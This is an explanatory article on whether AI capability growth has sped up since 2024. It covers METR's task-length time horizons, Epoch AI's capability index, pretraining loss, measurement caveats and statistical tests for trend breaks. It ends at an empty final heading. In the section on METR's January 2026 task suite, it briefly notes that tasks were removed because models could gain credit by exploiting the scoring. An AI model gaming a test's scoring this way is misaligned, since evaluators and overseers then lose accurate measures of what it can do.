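# Trend Breaks in AI Capability Growth

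## Capability trends and what counts as a break in one

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence come from plotting a measure of what AI models can do against their release dates, fitting a straight line through the points, and extending it. The threshold date is the date at which the extended line crosses a chosen level of ability. This method assumes that the slope will stay the same, but sometimes it changes. A trend break is a lasting change in how fast a measure of capability grows, as opposed to a single good or bad result. A line fitted to data from before a break gives the wrong date for a threshold reached after it.

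METR, a research nonprofit, produced the best-known trend line of this kind. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the length of software task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By extending the trend, they estimated that AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They warned that the growth rate could change and might already have risen in 2024.

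People rely on such trend lines partly because ordinary benchmarks can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that bad and terrible models both score 0%, while good and superb models both score 100%. Models move through the range in between too quickly to show a long trend. A measure that covers many years of models gives forecasters a trend to extend. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's trend line with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development.

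### Three measures of capability

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR timed software professionals on a set of tasks and ran the models on the same ones. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and rewriting a financial testing tool to run thirty times faster takes about eight hours. For each model, METR then fitted a curve of success rate against task length and found the length at which it passes 50%. GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP podcast, episode 47, 2026). The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the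 calculation ignores how long the model takes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the AI research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of model ability. The method estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, near the floor when its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty and near 100% when it is far above. Because benchmarks have some tested models in common, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI currently combines 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has no natural zero,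 so differences between scores can be compared with the gap between those two models, but GPT-5's higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, one that gave them one quarter would score 1.39, and one that gave them a probability of one would score 0. Researchers also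 call this number log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns against comparing scores across model families, because the scores depend heavily on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens.

### What a model goes through before it answers

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. The post also made public the company's record of pretraining loss.

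The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earned a reward, for instance because a program passed its tests or a sum came out right. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. A reasoning model is one that has learned through RL to write out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

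Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer people's questions, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A reasoning model can use more of it on a hard question by writing more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) says that GPT-5 automatically switches between replying quickly and thinking for longer.

Pretraining loss captures only the first of these stages, so it can miss large capability gains. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149 (Epoch AI lists 129 and 147, a somewhat smaller gap). Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL.

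A trend break can appear in one measure but not another. OpenAI's loss figures depart from their old trend in 2026, while the ECI does not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that only one measure shows a break because models differ in how well they use additional output.

A regime is a period between breaks in which the same causes drive progress, so that one trend describes it. Naming the cause of a regime is harder than spotting the regime, because several possible causes can appear together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier use of RL, greater inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

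### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as long as the step from 8 to 16. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals therefore forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, while on an ordinary chart it curves upward more and more steeply. For this reason, forecasters plot time horizons logarithmically and describe the slope by the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth.

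If the doubling time is $d$ months, the quantity grows in a year by a factor of

$$2^{12/d}$$

With a doubling time of 7 months, the time horizon doubles about 1.7 times a year and grows by a factor of 3.3. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it doubles about 3.4 times a year and grows by a factor of about 11. (The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* rounds this to 10.) Halving the doubling time makes the line twice as steep and squares the yearly growth factor. After two years, a horizon of one hour would grow to about 11 hours at the slower rate and about 116 hours, or nearly three working weeks, at the faster one.

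The ECI needs no such conversion, since Epoch AI reports its growth in points per year. Pretraining loss is already logarithmic, so a fall of 0.1 means the typical probability assigned to the correct token has risen by about 10.5%, whatever the starting loss.

The slope of a line on a logarithmic chart is also less sensitive to measurement error than its height. If every measured horizon is too long by the same factor, the whole line is too high, but its slope is still correct. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled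 people, which would make the error grow with task length and change the slope.

### Four departures from a line

Suppose a laboratory releases a model every six months. The table gives invented time horizons, in minutes, for five releases.

| Pattern | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Slope change | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 640 |
| Level shift | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 320 |
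| Steady curvature | 10 | 20 | 48 | 135 | 453 |
| Outlier | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 160 |

In a slope change, the growth rate changes. Here the horizon doubles every six months until the third release and every three months after that. The third release is therefore the breakpoint, the date at which a fitted line changes slope. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line of this shape to OpenAI's figures and puts the breakpoint in February 2026.

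In a level shift, the curve jumps once and then grows at its old rate. For example, if each model usually doubles the horizon, the fourth might quadruple it and the fifth double it again. By the strict definition, this is not a trend break because the growth rate is the same before and after the jump, but the curve still reaches every later threshold sooner than it otherwise would have.

In a steadily curving trend, each release multiplies the horizon by a little more than the last one did (by 2, then 2.4, 2.8 and 3.4). The trend has no breakpoint, but a search for one will still return a date. An outlier is a single result off the trend, such as a lucky score or the score of an unusually large model, after which the series returns to where it would have been.

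The slope change, the level shift and the outlier are identical through the first four releases (10, 20, 40, 160), so no statistical method could tell them apart on the day the fourth model came out. Real series can also combine these changes. On three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, a jump together with a steeper slope best described the change around 2024.

### The same points, read differently

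A fifth point is not always enough to identify the pattern either. The level-shift row, 10, 20, 40, 160, 320, fits a jump exactly. But a single straight line on the logarithmic chart, doubling every 4.6 months, comes within about a third of every point. A line with a breakpoint at the third release fits slightly better, as does a smooth upward curve. If each measurement could easily be off by a third, all four fits are consistent with the data. But their forecasts of the horizon a year after the fifth release differ considerably: 21 hours for the jump followed by the old rate, 32 for the single line, 49 for the line with a breakpoint and 65 for the smooth curve.

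Measurement error that large is realistic. Claude Fable 5's ECI score has a 90% confidence interval from 159 to 166. That 7-point range equals more than five months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year.

Arguments about actual breaks are often about whether the trend jumped to a new level, changed slope, or both. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a METR chart of capability scores for Anthropic's models. METR had argued against a jump alone. dprkay found that a jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, fit the points quite well if the slope also rose to 1.63 times its earlier value. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI's loss figures reflect two years of delayed pretraining work delivering results at once. If so, the steep stretch should end when the backlog runs out, and the apparent change in slope would be closer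 to a level shift.

The choice of models also affects the trend. Trend lines usually run through the frontier, meaning the best score so far from any developer, so they follow whichever company leads. A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts, splits the ECI frontier by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A combined chart can make the industry seem to keep accelerating even though each of these companies sped up only once.

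Finally, whether a curve bends depends on the scale. The straight-line row of the table gains 10 minutes, then 20, 40 and 80, so it curves sharply upwards on a chart with a linear axis. If a model family's ECI rises steadily, its scores on any single benchmark will follow an S-curve, appearing to take off in the middle and stall near the top.

Measuring progress by the logarithm of human time can also distort the trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart. If models improved at a constant rate in terms of difficulty, their horizons would grow quickly over the short tasks, and progress would then appear to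 slow.

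## The faster growth in task length since 2024

On METR's measure, the length of task that the best models can complete doubled about every 200 days from 2019 to 2025. Among models released since the start of 2024, it doubled every 89 to 109 days, depending on which version of METR's task suite is used. Part of that difference could come from the way METR calculates time horizons from test results.

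### From timed tasks to a time horizon

For the original study, Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest are 66 questions that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 tasks, from the HCAST collection, cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity and take from a minute to around 30 hours. The other seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each with a set length of eight hours.

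METR had professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the longer tasks in the same computing environment as the models, and paid them bonuses for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable human time, so it estimated one.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at human level, so a model that gets most of the way there earns nothing. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

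$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The fitting procedure picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the model's actual results most likely, with less weight on tasks that have many near-copies in the suite. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. At 80% it is

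$$h_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a slope $\beta$ of about 1. With that slope, the model succeeds on a third of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and a fifth of tasks four times as long.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

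METR estimates the uncertainty in the trend line by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts thousands of times and refitting the line each time.

### The seven-month trend and the first hint of a faster one

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported results for 13 models, starting with GPT-2 from 2019. The 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days), and the 80% horizon every 213 days.

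In exploratory work, the researchers first tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on only the longer tasks and found a doubling time of about six months. When they kept only the 2024 models, the doubling time dropped to about three months. An estimate that depends so heavily on which models are included is a poor basis for a forecast, so they wrote the very short questions, which even GPT-2 can sometimes answer, and extended the series back to 2019.

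The longer series established the seven-month trend but did not settle whether growth had sped up in 2024. On the full suite, task length still doubled every 104 days among the 2024 models alone. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both lay above the long-run line. Kwa and colleagues called the gap "difficult to distinguish from noise", although it remained when they replaced pass-or-fail marks with continuous scores. They found an even shorter doubling time, around 70 days, on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. But they distrusted that result because the people who estimated how long the problems take had underestimated the easiest ones, which makes weak models look weaker and the trend steeper.

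Five months later the speed-up still looked modest. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought an 8-hour horizon by that August was possible, but GPT-5 fell far short of that. The 185 days for 2024 is much longer than METR's 104 days for that year's models. With so few releases in a year, the slope depends heavily on which models are included and where the year begins and ends.

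### The new task suite of January 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the task suite in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which brought the total to 228. Most of the removals and alterations dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks on which a model could get credit by exploiting the scoring. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests.

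The new estimates made the trend steeper because they were lower for early models and higher for later ones. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and from 8.5 to 3.6. Those for later models rose, from 94 minutes to 121 for OpenAI's o3, from 138 to 214 for GPT-5 and from 289 to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Accounts of the METR trend quote doubling times of three, four and seven months, often without saying which period they cover. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to the original chart, which gave seven months. The table gives METR's own figures in days.

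| Models included | March 2025 paper | Old suite, data to late 2025 | New suite, data to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 212 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 191 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 104 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time of "seven months" describes the whole period since 2019. "Four months" fits either the new suite since 2023 or, more loosely, the old suite since 2024, and "three months" fits the new suite since 2024. The 104-day figure in the March 2025 column covers only 2024's models, and the 191-day figure excludes the very short questions. METR gave confidence intervals for the estimates since 2023 (129 to 211 days on the old suite, 107 to 161 on the new), but not for those since 2024.

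The figure for the whole period did not change because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and instead combined their old estimates with the new ones. With the GPT-4 points lower and the latest points higher, the middle of the series falls below a straight line, and METR noted that such a line now fits slightly less well. A real change of slope would produce this pattern, but so could a new set of tasks that happens to be harder for GPT-4 and easier for GPT-5.

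### The horizons of 2026 and the ceiling of the suite

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that guess much too conservative, but still did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

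METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, and put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. That was the last point on the chart from this suite. METR lacked the capacity to test every release, so the chart has no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

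A model's horizon is easy to locate when the model succeeds at most shorter tasks and fails at most longer ones. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and only 31 of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31. It therefore has very few tasks that a model with a 16-hour horizon is likely to fail. METR has to estimate where the curve crosses 50% by extending the slope it fitted on shorter tasks, so small differences in that slope change the estimate by hours.

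METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that failing very easy tasks can raise a model's measured time horizon. Strong models sometimes fail such tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower overall, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. When Alexander Barry edited Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better.

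METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its new suite, then a month old, as already nearly saturated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of capability tests, which has far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time for task length is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. METR had measured nearly the same doubling time, 109 days, on its old suite for models since 2024.

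### Could the measurement explain the speed-up?

The change of task suite explains only a small part of the faster growth. On the old tasks, METR's estimated doubling time was already 109 days for models released since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole period. The new tasks shortened it by another 20 days. The new testing software made even less difference. When METR ran three models on the new suite with both the old and new software, their time horizons were nearly the same.

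METR's modelling choices are more suspect, because most of the alternatives Barry tried lower the newest models' horizons and leave older ones roughly unchanged. Until March 2026, METR's code mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, and removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curve shapes would cut them by up to 35%.

Errors in the task lengths also inflate the newest models' horizons. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which raises the measured horizons of models that can do those tasks. Barry added extra random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no error. Opus 4.6's horizon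 dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, while those of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. Barry warned against relying on the exact figure, since the same amount of added error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

A handful of tasks can affect the results as much as any of this. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changes most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. But the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is not enough to show a change of pace, because going from 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months implies a doubling time of about two months, while going from 5 to 7 implies about five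 months.

Over a longer period, these corrections are too small to remove the speed-up. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, 27 months later, is 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of about 110 days. Barry's lowest corrected estimate for Opus 4.6, which leaves out the public tasks and adjusts for errors in task length, is 5 hours and 9 minutes. That implies a doubling time of about 130 days, or about 160 using GPT-4's higher score from the old suite. At the long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of little more than an hour. For that to be the true figure, METR's estimate would have to be about ten times too high for Opus 4.6, without a similar error for GPT-4.

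This calculation treats every doubling as equal, but by Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, a model can go from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks with little real improvement. The best models crossed that range during 2024, when the speed-up supposedly began. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. Much of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from how the task-length scale is spaced rather than from faster improvement in the models.

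The easy range could not account for the later growth, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, because all of it is above that range. This growth took a little over 11 months, a doubling time of just under 100 days, or about 145 with Barry's lowest estimate. Both horizons have wide error bars, so this two-point estimate is a rough check and cannot replace a fitted trend. But it suggests that the evidence for fast growth is stronger for 2025 than for 2024, even though 2024 is the usual date given for the break. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth of the horizons.

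### The 80% horizon

The 80% horizon grew as fast as the 50% horizon up to March 2025 but has lagged since, which suggests that models have not simply become better across the board. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon, while for Opus 4.6 the ratio is about ten. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes to about 70 in the 11 months between the two models, doubling about every five months. This is faster than the old trend but much slower than the growth at 50%. The true pace is probably slower still, because the March 2026 correction raised the 80% horizons of older models most.

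The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may have widened because models can now do much longer tasks but haven't become correspondingly dependable. It may instead come from the fitted curve, because failures on easy tasks push the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. In Barry's edited data, where Opus 4.6 never fails a task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours, and the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon falls back below five.

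Barry also tried giving all models the same slope $\beta$. The ratio between the two horizons is then the same for every model, so both horizons must grow at the same rate. This version predicted held-out results better than any other curve Barry tested. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that it beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. The data therefore contain little evidence of a separate slope for each model, though this does not prove that reliability has kept pace, because the shared slope assumes it. METR says that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar and that it expects the same at higher success rates. It does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and could be distorted by a single broken one.

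### Software and everything else

METR's tasks are almost all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with instructions that make sense without background knowledge and answers that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real-world work messier, such as a changing environment or limited resources. The average score was 3.2, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points.

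A penalty for messiness lowers the horizon, but it changes the growth rate only if the penalty grows or shrinks over time. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that it did. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and tidier halves of the suite. METR later measured horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

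METR also says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of someone's job. The people it timed were new to each task, and the original study found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff to fix problems in code the staff maintained. Work that passes automatic tests may also not be good enough to use. METR researchers reported in METR's *Notes* in March 2026 that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

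These replies mostly concern how long the horizons are. It is less clear whether growth since 2024 has been as fast outside software, because METR's evidence on messy tasks mainly covers the period before the faster growth of 2025. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures on which it found an acceleration are weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. In the November 2026 tests, models did much worse on work that depends on judgement. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

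*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from the models' ECI scores, so part of the gap may come from the conversion rather than METR's measurements. A constant gap would not change the growth rate, but OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. That is more serious for the trend, though four months at one company is a short record.

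## Testing whether the slope changed

METR's doubling times became shorter in 2024, but each is estimated from a line fitted to a small number of models. Random scatter can make the last few points of a steady trend look steeper than the rest. Economists have long had methods for telling a real break from scatter, and Epoch AI has applied similar ones to the ECI, METR's time horizons and two other measures.

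### Why a bent line always fits at least as well

Suppose a measure of capability $y$ rises along a straight line until the date $\tau$ and at a different slope after it:

$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

The slope is $b$ before the breakpoint and $b+c$ after it, so a straight line is the special case in which $c$ is zero. Least squares, the usual fitting method, minimizes the sum of squared distances between the points and the line. Since $c$ can be zero, the bent line can never fit worse than the straight one. In practice it nearly always fits better, because scatter tilts the later points slightly. The improvement is evidence of a break only if it is larger than scatter would usually produce.

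In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for a break at a date known in advance, such as the start of a war. The researcher fits one line to all $n$ points, then separate lines to the points before and after the date, and calculates

$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/2}{S_2/(n-4)}$$

where $S_1$ is the sum of squared errors for the single line and $S_2$ is the total for the two separate ones. The 2 counts the extra parameters, a second starting level and a second slope. If nothing changed, $F$ is usually close to 1. The two lines do not have to meet, so a level shift can produce a large $F$ just as a slope change can.

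The test is valid only if the date was chosen without looking at the data. Someone who picks September 2024 because scores seemed to rise faster afterwards will find a break too easily, and so will someone who tries every date and keeps the one with the largest $F$. In 1993, Donald Andrews calculated how much larger $F$ must be to count as significant after such a search. When two coefficients may change and the search covers the middle 70% of a long series, the threshold at the 5% level rises from about 3 to nearly 6. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, reviewed these tests and used them to look for changes in the growth of US labour productivity.

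These thresholds are less reliable for AI capability, where the series are short and include only record-setting models. A model joins the frontier only if it scores higher than every earlier one, so models whose scores are too high by luck are more likely to be included.

Another approach is to charge a bent line for its extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln(S/n) + k\ln n$$

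where $S$ is the sum of squared errors and $k$ the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. A bend adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope. With 17 points, it lowers the BIC only if it cuts the squared error by at least 28%. The related Akaike criterion (AIC) charges 2 per parameter instead of $\ln n$, which brings the requirement down to 21%. Both count the breakpoint as one parameter, although being free to search through every date gives a line more room to fit noise than one ordinary parameter does.

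The test most like forecasting is to hold back the latest data, fit a straight line and a bent line to the rest, and compare how well each predicts the held-back data. If the bend only fit noise, the bent line will usually predict worse than the straight one.

### How long a change stays hidden

Suppose the best ECI score has been rising by 8 points a year and suddenly starts rising by 15, while individual models scatter around the trend by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The gap between the two trends grows by 7 points a year, so a model exactly on the new trend would be 1.75 points above the old one after three months and 3.5 points above it after six. If the trend had not changed, scatter would still put about one model in five at least 1.75 points above it, and about one in 25 at least 3.5 points above it.

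Several releases together give an answer sooner than one. If a new record-holder comes out every two months, and the forecaster somehow knows the old line and the date of the change exactly, the combined evidence reaches two standard errors after about six months and three after eight. As a rule of thumb, the number of years needed to reach two standard errors is

$$T \approx \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{3}{r}}\right)^{2/3}$$

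where $\sigma$ is the scatter, $\Delta$ the change in slope and $r$ the number of new record-holders a year. Doubling the scatter lengthens the wait by 59%, while doubling the number of releases shortens it by only 21%. Real forecasters know neither the old line nor the date exactly, so they have to wait longer than this.

### The formula behind the ECI

Epoch AI builds the ECI with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

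$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply its scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same models should score 25% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, so equal gains in score can represent very different amounts of progress.

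In the original version, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a positive number and dividing every slope by that number. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

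Epoch AI now fits the formula with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The fit doesn't use release dates, so a bend in the index cannot come from an assumption about how capability changes over time, though it can come from the choice of benchmarks.

### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested how soon this method would detect a speed-up by using artificial data. Their simulated models improved by 0.55 units a year until a set date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. They added random noise and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They estimated capabilities from those scores, fitted a bent line to the frontier and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope rose by more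 than a set factor.

With moderate noise, they detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all models sped up. That is faster than in the worked example above because their conditions were easier. One of their units is worth about 24 ECI points, so a doubling added 13 points a year, compared with 7 in the worked example, and their example noise level is only about 1.2 points. With those numbers and a new record every two months, the rule of thumb also gives about three months.

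Noise affected the detection delay more than any other factor tested. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long, almost exactly what the rule of thumb predicts. The size of the acceleration made little difference, which surprised the researchers and does not fit the rule.

The method's main weakness is false alarms. In simulations where the growth rate never changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently sped up, and the method never misses a real speed-up, an alarm should raise that chance only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need other evidence.

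### A breakpoint in April 2024

On real scores, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just under the 2 they required, so it did not count as a detection. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the factor fell to about 1.7 and the breakpoint moved to mid-2024.

Epoch AI reported a similar result in December 2025. Its data covered 149 models released over the previous four years, but it fitted only the 17 that set a new record. For each of 5,000 possible breakpoints, it fitted two lines that had to meet there, then kept the date with the smallest error.

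| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before (ECI points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after (ECI points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The bend lowered the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0 and the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6, which implies that it cut the squared error by about 42%, well over the 28% needed to lower the BIC. Epoch AI expresses this as a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who first thought the two lines equally likely should now give the bent one about an 85% chance. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random resamples of the 17 points, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. The 80% figure overstates the support for a bend, because resampling repeats some points, which tends to favour the more flexible line.

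The evidence that growth sped up is fairly good, but the date of the change is uncertain by well over a year. The best estimate is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and the whole 90% interval falls before that release.

### Eight curves and four measures

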